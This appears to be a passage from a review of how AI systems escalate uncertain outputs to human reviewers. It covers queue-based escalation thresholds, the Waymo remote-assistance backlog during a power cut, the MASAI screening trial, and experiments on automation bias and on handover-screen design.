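Here V(q) is the expected total of all future costs when q cases are in the queue. The difference between the two V terms is the amount one more case in the queue adds to that total, called the shadow price of capacity. It rises with the backlog, so the escalation threshold should rise too. A system that escalates anything above a 3% chance of error on a quiet morning might escalate only cases above 8% on a busy afternoon.

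When the system becomes less reliable, the threshold should usually fall, because outputs with the same score now contain more errors. But an unreliable system will also escalate more cases in the coming hours, which makes each place in the queue more valuable and is a reason to raise the threshold. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls only if the added risk of error outweighs the added congestion. They expect this to hold where a missed error does far more harm than a delay.

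Their last result shows the limits of adjusting the threshold. Suppose a safety rule requires the prescription service to escalate 300 cases on a normal day and 600 on a day when the system is unreliable. If one day in 20 is unreliable, the average is 315 cases a day, just within the eight reviewers' capacity of 320. If one day in five is unreliable, the average is 360. No threshold policy can then satisfy the safety rule and stop the queue from growing indefinitely, so the service has to hire reviewers or accept fewer requests.

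In a simulation of content moderation, the average cost was 58.4 with a fixed threshold, 27.0 with one that adjusted to the queue, and 26.1 with one that also adjusted to reliability. The first gain is probably exaggerated because the fixed threshold was poorly set. An average of only 0.22 cases were waiting or under review, so five reviewers sat almost idle while 41% of cases ended in severe errors. A sensible manager would soon have lowered the threshold. The second gain is more believable. Adjusting to reliability barely changed the total cost, but it cut the severe error rate from 4.7% to 2.5%.

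A system can base escalation on its own reliability only if it has an estimate of how often it is wrong, and that estimate comes from expert reviews. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that starts without one. An answer is checked only if the model escalates it, and the result arrives only after an expert reaches that case in the queue. If the first few escalated answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the model may stop escalating at that level, and later errors there will go undetected. To prevent this, the proposed method uses the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far. The model then keeps escalating cases at confidence levels with few reviews until there is enough evidence, unless the queue is too long.

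One test used small Qwen models and simulated experts, and measured confidence as the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. On medical exam questions, the larger model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. The extra loss, compared with a system given its true accuracy from the start, was 20 to 65 times as large for a rule that treated these scores as accurate as for the best method tested. A busy service should therefore keep sending a sample of its confident outputs for review, even though those reviews look like the easiest to drop.

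Both papers assume that the experts are always right. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume instead that reviewers miss some errors, and that a missed error may come back later as extra work for the same team. They treat the team as a single server, for which the mean wait is

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean service time

where ρ is the share of time the team is busy and c² measures how much service times vary. The first factor is 3 when the team is busy 75% of the time and 15 when it is busy 94% of the time.

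The second factor explains how faster work can lengthen a queue. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that slips through and takes more than two hours to fix. The average time falls to 51 minutes, but c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. Waits are longer with AI unless the workload would keep a team working by hand busy at least 76% of the time. A manager who tracks only the average review time would miss the longer waits.

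Bartolucci and Vivo also work out how a rational reviewer responds as the queue grows. Each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so the reviewer checks only drafts whose chance of error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the loss from delaying the queue by a minute, κ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors and K is the loss from a missed error. When error-prone drafts became more common in their example, the cut-off rose from 11% to 33%, so reviewers passed more drafts unread and spent less time on the others.

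The reviewers in this model and the software in Wang and Rachev's both respond to a backlog by raising their thresholds. When the system does this, anyone can count in the log the extra cases it answered on its own, but when reviewers do it, the log shows only completed reviews. This is a good reason to let the system do the rationing, under a rule that someone has approved, before reviewers have to do it privately.

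### When the queue is full

When a service escalates more cases than its reviewers can handle, it can let the AI answer more of them without review, refuse some, make people wait or shorten the reviews. Reviews tend to get shorter because that can happen without anyone deciding it.

On the day with 600 escalations, 400 cases are doubtful and 200 are very doubtful. Together they contain about 70 errors. Eight reviewers spending 12 minutes per case can review all 200 very doubtful cases and 120 of the doubtful ones. At a 60% catch rate, they will find about 34 errors. Rushing through all 600 would find more only if their catch rate stayed above 48%, and hurried reviewers usually catch less.

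Answering the other 280 doubtful cases costs 10 more per case than reviewing them, or 2,800 for the day. Refusing very doubtful cases instead of reviewing them would cost an extra 80 each. The service should therefore give up reviews of doubtful cases before reviews of very doubtful ones, because they save less. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves more generally that an expert who can take only a fixed share of the work should get the cases where the expert's advantage over the machine is greatest.

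If a wrong output costs 10,000, refusing a doubtful case is better than answering it, whichever of the example's two refusal costs applies. The system should then refuse at once, so the patient doesn't wait days in the queue first.

Waiting is often the best choice for renewals, as long as the service sorts the queue by when each patient needs a decision. The woman with nine lisinopril tablets can wait until next week, so reviewers can first handle the request of someone who took their last tablet this morning. After the day of 600 cases, new arrivals wait about seven working hours if reviewers take cases in order, a delay that few people with a week's supply would notice.

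*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes capping reviewers' time, for example at 100 hours a week, to protect the quality of review. A case counts as finished only after a review of the required depth, and unfinished work carries over to the next period. If cases are harder than expected, reviewers finish fewer of them instead of speeding up. An institution would set the cap by comparing daily workload with error rates in its own records and staying below the point where errors start to rise. It would then use seeded errors to detect any later decline in review quality.

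The cap ensures that reviewers are never asked for more hours than they have, but the queue can still be long. If demand stays above the cap, Naito writes, the institution must limit how much each person can submit, hold a lottery or accept a growing backlog. None of these options is attractive, but the people affected can see them and complain, whereas they can't see that a review was hurried.

Naito also shows why hiring may not be enough. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets only 2.6 years of growth. The argument applies where anyone can submit and AI makes submitting easy, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. Naito excludes diagnosis by a hospital's own staff, because the hospital controls its caseload. An online prescription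 service falls somewhere in between. Anyone can apply, but each person has a limited number of prescriptions, so growth should eventually slow and hiring could catch up.

One part of the proposal would transfer badly to medicine. People who exceed their allowance would wait longer rather than pay a fee, so that rich applicants couldn't buy up the reviewers' time. That seems fair between patent applicants, but waiting itself harms patients, and those who need the most reviews are often the sickest. No institution has tested the scheme, either.

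### When every case is doubtful at once

The calculations so far assume that cases arrive independently. That assumption failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses and to many traffic lights.

Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask a person at a remote centre to confirm its choice. Such requests are normally occasional, but during a power cut one Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions and the requests spiked. A backlog built up, some replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

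The company adopted the rule of asking for confirmation in its early days, as a precaution, and says the rule worked in smaller outages. Each request was probably reasonable on its own. But a car blocks the road while it waits for an answer, so the rule created a hazard once replies slowed down.

Waymo (2026) reported that, as of February 2026, it had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. One person for about 43 cars may be enough when cars run into trouble separately, but it is far too few when hundreds have the same problem within an hour. Hiring enough people for such a day would leave most of them idle for the rest of the year.

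Waymo chose to reduce its cars' requests for help by giving them information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. In effect, it has raised the threshold for requesting help in one well-understood situation. Waymo did this after the event, whereas Wang and Rachev's system would have raised the threshold as the backlog grew. Whether the change is safe depends on how often remote staff had told a car to do something different. If they almost always confirmed the car's choice, the requests were mostly a waste of time, but if they corrected one in 50, the cars will now make those mistakes unsupervised. Waymo's account doesn't include this figure. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed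 how often their remote staff step in.

A single event can overload the review queue in other services too, as the power cut did for Waymo. A drug recall or a laboratory system that stops sending results could make thousands of prescription renewals uncertain in one morning. Designers should list such events and decide in advance what the system does without a reviewer. Waymo's cars could at least park, and a prescription service might give anyone about to run out of a low-risk drug a week's supply to keep them on their treatment while the queue clears.

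### Planning the load in advance

Staffing the review queue is much easier when an organization can plan the work, as breast screening in Sweden shows. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but in the MASAI trial an AI risk score determined whether an examination needed a second reader. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations meant to fall at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on images scored 8 or higher.

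The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers found after a clear screening and before the next one, so they include those the readers missed.

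| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The trial ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, the non-inferiority limit set in advance. It didn't show that AI reduced them, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

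The trial is strong evidence that an organization can move expert time from low-risk to high-risk cases without harming patients, but it is weaker evidence about escalating uncertain outputs. The score measured the risk of cancer, not the chance that the software was wrong, and a radiologist still read every image. The marks on the images may also explain much of the gain in detection, and the trial can't separate their effect from that of the routing. It took place in one region of Sweden, with one brand of software, and most of its 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. The 44% saving was in readings, not minutes, so the saving in time may differ.

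The software flagged about 1% of examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall all of these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but Hernström and colleagues report that they used their own judgment and recalled only 38.9%. Difficult cases went to a meeting of two radiologists. There were 2,023 of these meetings with AI and 1,958 without, so the AI saved work on routine images without adding many meetings.

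Screening suits this kind of planning because the clinics know how many women they have invited, and an image can usually wait a day to be read. The software put 7.2% of examinations in the top group, somewhat fewer than the intended 10%. If it had put twice as many there, the radiologists would have had only about 6% more readings to do, because second readings are few compared with the large and steady number of first readings. In the prescription service, reviewers see only escalated cases, so doubling the escalations doubles their work.

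## How people decide when the system withholds its output or asks for review

Researchers usually test an escalation rule without putting it into use. They collect people's decisions and the system's outputs on the same cases, then calculate how accurate the two would be together if the system kept some cases and passed on the rest. Bary and colleagues calculated their accuracies above 99% this way. The calculation assumes that people who receive a case from an AI system decide it exactly as they would if the system didn't exist. Experiments have tested that assumption and found that people's accuracy depends on what the handover screen shows them.

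### Withholding one prediction among several

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients in nine US states. Every patient in the study had acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, treated with steroids. A patient can have any number of these conditions, or none, so each case needed three treatment decisions.

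Each clinician worked through nine cases based on real patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI model scored each possible cause from 0 to 100, and in three of those six at least one score was likely to mislead. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores likely to mislead. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, so the study measured how clinicians respond to withholding, not how well a system can spot its own errors. About nine in ten of the hidden scores were wrong.

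The results for those conditions were:

| | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatment but didn't get it | Got treatment without needing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Misleading scores withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

(Each column comes from a separate statistical model, so the rates in a row don't fit together exactly.)

Misleading scores lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 points, and hiding the scores restored 5 of those points. A simulation would have assumed that clinicians get 62% of the withheld conditions right, but they got 55%. This difference could be due to chance, because the estimates are imprecise. But the rise in untreated patients from 31% to 42% was statistically significant.

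Withholding the misleading scores helped only by reducing unnecessary treatments. Clinicians missed needed treatments about as often when the scores were hidden as when they were shown. How much withholding helps therefore depends on how harmful each mistake is. For 100 conditions that need treatment and 100 that don't, if each mistake counts as 1, the total harm is 71 without AI, 96 with misleading scores and 83 with the scores hidden, so withholding undoes about half of the added harm. If a missed treatment counts as 5, the totals are 195, 260 and 251, and withholding undoes only about a seventh. Jabbour and colleagues think undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake in this illness.

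Clinicians may have treated less when a score was missing because they took its absence to mean that the model had found no disease. The researchers tried to prevent this by having clinicians in the withholding group select a statement, before their first case with AI, that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". These clinicians also had to rate the likelihood of all three causes in every case, so they can't simply have forgotten the hidden one. But selecting a statement once is weak protection against the habit of reading an empty field as a sign that nothing is wrong. Much hospital software flags what it finds, so that reading is usually correct.

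Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the displayed scores drew attention away from the hidden score. If the model gives heart failure a score of 85, the clinician has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and less reason to look for pneumonia as well.

A third possibility is that some of the rise in missed treatments came from tiredness or haste later in the survey, since the cases without AI always came first. But all the clinicians saw the cases in this order, and missed treatments rose by only 2 points, from 35% to 37%, among the 78 who had used decision-support tools at work, compared with 13 points among the 181 who hadn't. This counts against the explanation, but it is only a hint that practice helps, because the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test differences between subgroups.

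### Telling people that the system deferred

An earlier experiment gave a more encouraging result. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online to look at photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and say whether an animal was present. All 80 photographs were ones on which an AI model had deferred. They were hard, with animals far away or half hidden, and the researchers chose them so that the model was right on exactly half. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four displays. The accuracies were as follows, with the right-hand column worked out from the published averages:

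| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | 56.4% |
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | 58.9% |

People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it would have predicted. The model had deferred on every photograph, so the message didn't identify the harder ones. Bondi and colleagues think it made people expect a difficult image and concentrate, though they didn't measure how long anyone looked.

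Showing the prediction lowered accuracy because people gained less from right predictions than they lost from wrong ones. When deferral was not mentioned, a right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People and the model tended to find the same photographs difficult. Most people would have agreed with the model's right predictions anyway, so seeing them changed few answers. People were guessing on the photographs the model got wrong, and they followed its predictions most when they were least sure.

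At those rates, showing a prediction helps only if the model is right more than 63% of the time (8.7 divided by 13.8). Over the whole collection, the model was right on 57.7% of the photographs it deferred and 97.8% of the rest. Showing its predictions on the deferred photographs would therefore have been slightly harmful. The break-even figure will differ in other tasks, and people may rely more on a system they know to be accurate, but a designer can estimate the figure with a small trial.

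The message that helped people find animals didn't stop clinicians from undertreating patients. The Serengeti task had one question, and when the model deferred with its prediction hidden, nothing else on the screen suggested an answer. In the hospital cases, clinicians saw only some of the model's scores. They rated cases as slightly harder when scores were missing, so they may have noticed the same warning, but it didn't make them more accurate. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result will hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise. The safest conclusion is that withholding the whole output is less misleading than withholding part of it.

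### Advice from a system that sometimes abstains

Abstaining can also change how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on personal finance, with 455 people in the analysis. Each person made eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan, and could change each answer after seeing the AI's advice. The AI advised one group every time, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

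| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among non-experts was small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. "Expert" here means someone in the top 30% for confidence in their own financial skill. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention.

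Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts' acceptance of advice from falling, rather than raising it above where it started. When their first answer was wrong, the two groups of experts began at similar levels, accepting 57% and 61% of the advice. Acceptance later fell to 41% with the constant adviser and was 67% with the one that abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this effect to mental effort, because experts who got a break from advice found the tasks about 20% less demanding. But by the paper's estimate, that relief explains only about 2 of the effect's 15 percentage points.

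The AI in this experiment abstained at random and never gave bad advice, so accepting more of its advice could do no harm. With a real system, it could. If a hospital withholds weak outputs, its senior doctors may pay more attention to the rest, including any that are wrong despite a high confidence score. Junior doctors may instead need to see the weak outputs, because withholding them removes help they were relying on. Before introducing abstention, an organization should check its effect on both groups, using cases where some of the advice is wrong.

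### When reviewers see a wrong answer

Escalated cases are more likely than others to carry a wrong output, so it matters how reviewers respond to one. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six suggestions.

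Physicians given error-free AI suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given suggestions with errors planted in half the cases scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the gap on the other cases was about twice as large. Using the suggestions was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

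The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after training. It can't show whether the training helps, because every participant had taken the course. It also can't show whether physicians do worse with advice that is wrong half the time than with no advice, because the comparison group received only correct advice.

Experience partly protects people against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

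The systems in these experiments are wrong far more often than a good system is in routine use. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). Pathologists were more accurate with the AI than without it, and in 9.1% of readings they changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one. Those pathologists saw every case, and reviewers who do so will probably benefit from seeing a reliable system's answer. The same may not be true of reviewers who see only the cases the system flagged as uncertain.

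*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on doubtful cases. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy. They raised it when the AI was very confident but lowered it when the AI was uncertain.

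The radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions, but by less than its accuracy justified. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose the starting chance of pneumonia is 50%, and the radiologist and the AI each put it at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, after looking at the X-ray. If the two opinions were independent, the combined odds would be 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is a 94% chance. If both are based on the same shadow in the image, the second opinion adds nothing and the chance is still about 80%. A radiologist who treats the opinions as independent therefore becomes too sure whenever the AI agrees.

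Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Their AI is an older image classifier, and they measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists because most of these conditions have no definitive test. But the results of the Serengeti experiment, which used a different task and different people, are consistent with theirs. When a system escalates because it is unsure, it should by default hide its answer until the reviewer has formed a view.

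### Explanations and warnings

Showing reviewers the reasons for an AI's answer, a common proposal for helping them find flaws, can make them rely on the AI more. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals for new ventures and made 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators had no AI, some saw only the AI's recommendation, and some also saw a written rationale. The rationales increased reliance on the AI, especially when it recommended rejection. Evaluators agreed with the AI more often when the text was more persuasive and consistent.

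Relying more on an AI is not a fault if the AI is usually right. An early version of the study found that evaluators with either kind of AI did better than those without. In later results, which iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reported in September 2026, rationales led to worse decisions than bare recommendations, because evaluators turned down promising proposals that a panel of human experts had backed. There is no single right answer about which ventures deserve support, so the result may not apply to questions that have one, such as whether a patient's potassium is too high.

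Medical evidence also gives little support to explanations as a safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions, describes an earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. An explanation helps when the reviewer can check it against something else. For example, a clinician can check "The last potassium result is from two years ago" against the patient's record. "Renewal is appropriate given stable long-term use" sounds just as helpful, but it encourages her to agree without giving her anything to verify.

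Warnings look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, three of which again came with planted errors. Half the physicians saw only ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The other half also saw its general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other AI models. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

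The trial tested both cues together, so either could have produced most of the effect. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Showing a green light on a shared mistake would be worse than showing no light, so a designer should test such a signal on errors the system actually made.

### Screeners who caught the errors

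Reviewers can resist a wrong output, as a study from child welfare shows. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined call workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate. An algorithm gave each report a risk score, but a fault meant that workers saw some wrong scores. The researchers could compare the score each worker saw with the correct one.

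The workers were good at spotting families whose displayed score was too low, and they sent more of them for investigation than would be expected from that score. They were often right to do so, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but whose true score was higher.

The workers had information that didn't depend on the score. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, summarizing the research, explains that the fault affected data about a family's earlier contact with child welfare services, and that the workers could look up the correct history themselves. They also had their own experience and the freedom to override the score. The people in the Serengeti experiment had only the same photograph as the model. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, giving radiologists the patient's clinical history improved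 their accuracy, but giving them the AI's predictions did not.

The study is limited as evidence about catch rates because it covers outcomes only for families whom a social worker visited and omits those whom the call workers wrongly screened out. Use of the tool also coincided with better-targeted investigations, as the share that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%, but other changes over the same period could have contributed. Still, the study examined real decisions and errors, which is rare in this field, and the result suggests that access to independent records may protect reviewers better than a warning does.

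### What prescribers want to see

Clinicians strongly support escalation in principle. In LaRocco and colleagues' survey of 136 US prescribers, published in June 2026, 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without a calibrated escalation mechanism, though this doesn't mean they would accept AI prescribing with one.

They cared about calibration as well as escalation. On a five-point safety scale, where 3 meant no safer than an AI that never escalates, an AI with calibrated escalation scored 3.71 and one with uncalibrated escalation scored 2.06, so they considered uncalibrated escalation less safe than none. That view is defensible if clinicians relax because they expect the system to alert them. By the cost rule, though, an uncalibrated system that still ranks its errors fairly well would be better than one that never escalates.

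What they wanted to see on an escalated case depended on the reason for the doubt:

| | Competing options with confidence values | Patient's record alone |
|---|---|---|
| Several drugs are defensible | 71.0% | 15.3% |
| Patients like this are rare in the training data | 36.9% | 46.9% |

The preference for seeing the record alone in the second case fits the experiments, but over a third of the clinicians still wanted the ranking. The clinicians reported what they find useful, which doesn't establish what makes them accurate, and people in the Serengeti experiment followed the model most when they were unsure. Most of the respondents also came from one university hospital system.

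The survey asked who would be responsible if an AI's prescription seriously harmed a patient. On average, clinicians held the AI company, the regulator and the health system more responsible than the clinician or the patient. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and escalated, and the clinician had agreed with the AI and documented why. Clinicians assigned a colleague slightly less of the blame when the AI had reported high confidence. So showing a confidence figure on the handover screen may affect how responsible a reviewer feels, which is another reason to be careful about displaying it.

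### Designing the handover screen

A handover screen can show the record alone, set out the options, or collect the reviewer's judgement before revealing the AI's output.

Showing the reviewer only the record suits unfamiliar cases and is the safest choice when the system has no sound basis for an opinion. The screen should explain the escalation by showing what is unknown, without suggesting a diagnosis. For example, it should show "No potassium result since 2024" rather than "possible high potassium". If the system assesses several conditions and withholds its output for one, the screen should mark that one "not assessed" in the same place and size as the others. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that even a clear message may not be enough. It may be better to hide the other predictions too until the reviewer has considered every condition, though nobody seems to have tested this.

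Presenting options suits ambiguous cases, where the system can identify the alternatives but the evidence doesn't favour one. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested a version in which people estimated whether a house would have a low, medium or high price. The screen showed the evidence relevant to each price range but hid the AI's prediction. A medical version could list the evidence for and against each drug. Most prescribers in the survey also wanted confidence values, but a list that puts 62% beside one drug and 21% beside another effectively recommends the first. Listing the drugs alphabetically, and making the values available only after the reviewer has chosen, would keep more of the benefit of an independent opinion.

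In the last design, the reviewer records a decision, then sees the AI's answer and may change it. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues that compared giving physicians the AI's opinion before or after they made their own judgment. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly did better than the AI alone.

When reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, the organization can also measure how often they would have been right unaided and whether the AI's answer then improved or worsened their judgment. If they see the AI's answer first, agreement could mean either that they checked it or that they accepted it without checking. A record of initial judgments would therefore make the 91% agreement rate in Utah's pilot easier to interpret.

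Judging first makes reviews slower. In the prescription example, a 12-minute review costs 20. If judging first adds two minutes, the review costs 23.3, and the catch rate has to rise to cover the difference. The rise must be nearly 7 percentage points for a doubtful case, with an expected loss of 50, but only 1.3 points for a very doubtful one, with an expected loss of 250. If every review took 14 minutes, eight reviewers could clear only about 34 of the 37.5 cases that arrive each hour. A service that can't hire a ninth reviewer could start by using this approach for the very doubtful cases. Even then, reviewers under time pressure might enter a token first answer.

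Software can save some of that time by comparing the two answers. If the reviewer's decision matches the AI's hidden one, the case can close without another step. If they differ, the reviewer sees the AI's answer, confirms or changes the decision, and names the fact that settled it. This also avoids the false confidence that Agarwal and colleagues found, since reviewers don't see the AI's answer when it matches theirs. For unfamiliar cases, the AI's answer should probably stay hidden even when the two differ.

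For the woman with nine lisinopril tablets, the clinician would see the drug and dose, the date her tablets run out, her last potassium result and its date, and a note that the system found no later result. The clinician would also have a link to her full record and a button to call her. The possible decisions would appear below, such as renewing for 90 days, renewing for 30 days with a blood test, or asking her to come in, with none selected in advance.

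## Workload, time pressure and loss of skill among reviewers

Even with a good handover screen, reviewers can miss an error because they have too little time for the case, have already checked too many others, have stopped looking because errors are so rare, or are out of practice now that the system does the routine work. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, a reviewer who gets 20 minutes for a case instead of 12 may still miss a kind of error that she hasn't seen for a month.

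### Too little time for each case

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, a figure laboratories need before running some genetic tests. At least two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was accurate on about half the images and made many mistakes on the others.

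| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = fully adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right judgements that became wrong with a wrong AI estimate | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

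(A judgement counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test.)

The countdown led to a statistically significant increase in how much people relied on the AI, but it didn't increase the number of judgements that changed from right to wrong. Those errors were larger under the countdown, though this comparison involves only 19 judgements in each condition.

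The 38 reversals make up about 7% of the 560 judgements made with AI. That figure probably understates the danger for escalated cases, because the 560 include every image on which the AI was right. But nobody made a second estimate without AI, so some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between two estimates made two weeks apart.

A countdown is also artificial. As Rosbach and colleagues point out, pathologists normally hurry because of the number of cases waiting. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, came closer to that situation in a laboratory experiment with roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* The participants recommended jokes to simulated customers. For each customer, they saw ratings of four jokes and chose one of eight others, and some could click a button to see an algorithm's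 choice. Their pay depended on how much the customer liked the joke and how soon the customer received it. In the busy version, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average, and participants could see the waiting line on the screen.

People took the algorithm's advice more often when they were busy. This helped those with a good algorithm, but those with a poor one made slightly worse recommendations than people with none. Only busy people with the good algorithm worked faster than those without one, especially in later rounds, when they increasingly accepted its choice by default.

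A system escalates the cases on which its output is weakest, so a busy reviewer is most tempted to follow that output where it is least reliable. Accepting a good algorithm's choice by default is sensible when a mistake costs a few cents, but not in these cases. Hiding the output until the reviewer has decided keeps the reviewer from following it, although a hurried reviewer may then simply guess. Designers also shouldn't assume that time pressure always increases reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it did and others in which it reduced reliance.

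### Too many cases in a row

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions, and a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were correct, because alerts often concern interactions that don't matter for the particular patient. But a doctor who rightly dismisses 30 warnings in a morning may dismiss the next one without reading it. People who review an AI's escalations can become inattentive in the same way. Physicians in Utah's pilot judged 31% of the AI's escalations overcautious.

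With AI drafts, reviewers develop the opposite habit and approve without reading. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that many US doctors now receive so many online messages from patients that answering them runs past working hours. Hospitals have introduced software that drafts the replies. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch the mistakes in such drafts by giving 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors. One draft overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and another treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

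Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients, four of which contained errors. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

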